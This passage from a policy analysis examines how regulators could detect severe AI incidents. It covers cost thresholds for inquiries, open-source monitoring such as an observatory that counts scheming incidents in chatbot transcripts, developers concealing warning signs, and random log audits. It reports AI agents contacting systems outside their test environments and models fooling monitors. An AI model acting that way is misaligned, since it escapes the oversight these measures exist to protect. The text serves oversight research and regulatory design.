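If regulators opened an inquiry whenever the probability of a severe incident reached 21%, about four in five inquiries would concern companies with no such incident. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an inquiry costs and what it might prevent.

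Suppose that discovering a severe incident early would prevent €20 million of harm, for example because the victims could repair their systems sooner. A step is worth taking if

cost < €20 million × probability of an incident × chance that the step exposes it

The costs in the table, which are invented, include the time of both the regulator and the company.

| Step | Cost | Chance of exposing a real incident | Worth taking above |
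|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letter | €40,000 | 10% | 2% |
| Detailed request about particular weeks | €1 million | 30% | 17% |
| Evaluation on the company's systems | €5 million | 50% | 50% |

With these figures, a standard letter is worth sending even to a company that shows no signals, because the 5% base rate of incidents exceeds the letter's 2% threshold. A hundred such letters would cost €4 million, and 95 would go to companies without an incident. The other five would expose an average of 0.5 incidents, preventing €10 million of harm. Signals matter more for the detailed requests and evaluations, which are too expensive to use on every company.

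The thresholds depend on how much harm an early discovery would prevent. If it would prevent €100 million of harm, the thresholds fall to 0.4%, 3% and 10%. If it would prevent €2 million, a letter would require a probability of 20%, and the other two steps would never be worthwhile.

Regulators may be shorter of staff than of money. The AI Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They would have to read the replies from more than 30 companies.

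### What outside monitoring can and cannot do

Watching for signals requires no legal powers, so independent groups could do it for the regulator. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines the related question of whether open-source intelligence, the systematic analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations.

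They concluded that open-source intelligence is "complementary, not primary". Outsiders can spot anomalies, track advances in AI capabilities and build a case for giving regulators access to private data, but they can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most revealing records, such as internal logs.

The study lists 12 kinds of observable trace and rates how feasible and how valuable each would be to monitor. User-published transcripts of AI systems misbehaving score high on both. Unexpected connections to outside servers are also highly valuable, but the feasibility of monitoring them is low without regulatory access and high with it. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are easy to collect but only moderately valuable. The list doesn't include delayed releases, resignations or job advertisements, because the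 study looked for signs of what the AI does rather than how its developer reacts.

The most developed example is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It collected more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Since ordinary users supply the transcripts, this method is unlikely to reveal an incident involving a model that only employees can use.

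Bollinger and colleagues are less convincing about traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. They call this traffic the most reliable detection point and suggest that outsiders can monitor it without special access. But they acknowledge that the cloud providers are the ones who can see it, and they rate the feasibility of monitoring it only as medium.

These findings are based on expert judgement, and the researchers had not tested their methods on real incidents. They published on 23 June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Later events fit their conclusion fairly well. Outsiders found agents' traces in public records, but mostly after OpenAI's disclosure gave them a reason to look.

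### How companies and employees might react

If developers know regulators are watching for delays and departures, some will hide them. A company can stop announcing release dates, describe security jobs vaguely or invent a harmless reason for a delay. If companies in the original worked example hid half the delays in incident quarters, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.3, and a visible delay would raise the probability of an incident only from 5% to about 7%.

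This is a good reason not to rely on signals that companies control. But a company takes a bigger risk by giving a false reason to a regulator than to the press, because it can be fined for a false reply to a formal request.

Inquiries could also discourage caution and candour. A company that expected an inquiry after every delay might release a model it had doubts about on time, or write a vaguer safety framework so that nobody could notice a change. OpenAI and Anthropic faced further questions in October about incidents they had disclosed. If a company avoided such questions by not disclosing its incidents, others would learn to do the same.

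A regulator can limit this by keeping its letters confidential, closing the matter when a company gives an explanation that officials can check, and reducing fines for companies that come forward. It can't remove the problem entirely, because a company that discloses an incident will always have to answer some questions about it.

Treating resignations as a signal could also harm employees. If resignations from a monitoring team might lead to an inquiry, managers may impose stricter confidentiality agreements or suspect whoever left most recently of talking. A regulator should therefore ask about the team's work rather than the people who left, and should never mention a resignation in its letter. In a team of ten, managers may still guess that a resignation prompted the inquiry.

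Another danger is that a competitor, or an investor betting on a fall in the company's share price, could plant a rumour. A sensible limit would be to let anonymous press reports alone justify an informal question but nothing more. The 2023 reports about Q*, for example, were widely read, but no hidden danger has emerged. Officials should also write down their estimated probability of an incident and their reasons before each step, so that someone can later compare the estimates with what the inquiries found.

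### Asking every developer the same questions

A regulator can reduce many of these problems by sending every developer the same questions each quarter. A cautious delay then doesn't trigger a letter, and a company that receives a letter can't infer that an employee has talked. The AI Office's requests of August 2026 show that it can question more than 30 companies at once.

The questions have to be specific, because a developer asked only about "serious incidents" can decide for itself what counts as serious. It would be better to ask how often agents contacted systems outside their test environments, and when staff found out. The regulator should also ask what share of its logs the company checked, since a report of no such contacts means little if the company checked only 20% of them. In terms of Dye's model, this question separates companies that have no bad news from those that never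 looked for it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest further questions about models that developers use in-house:

- how long the models work without human steering;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

They accept that detailed answers could expose trade secrets or help someone evade the safeguards, so they propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

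Whether a developer answers honestly also depends on the penalty for lying and the chance of being caught. Suppose a regulator picks one of five developers at random each quarter, and auditors search its logs for four random weeks out of the thirteen. If the auditors missed nothing, a false answer about one particular week would have about a 6% chance of exposure. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, so the expected penalty could reach about €74 million. With California's maximum of $1 million per violation, it would be only about $60,000.

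Random audits would also identify quarters without incidents, which researchers need to count false alarms. However, four audits a year would produce results very slowly, and each would take a lot of work. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking only part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that such work is worth the time.

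The AI Act doesn't explicitly provide for random audits of a company's logs. The Commission could approximate them by sending a detailed Article 91 request to a randomly chosen provider, because it needs no suspicion to do so. It could then use delays, departures and other signals to decide which of the remaining companies' answers to check first.
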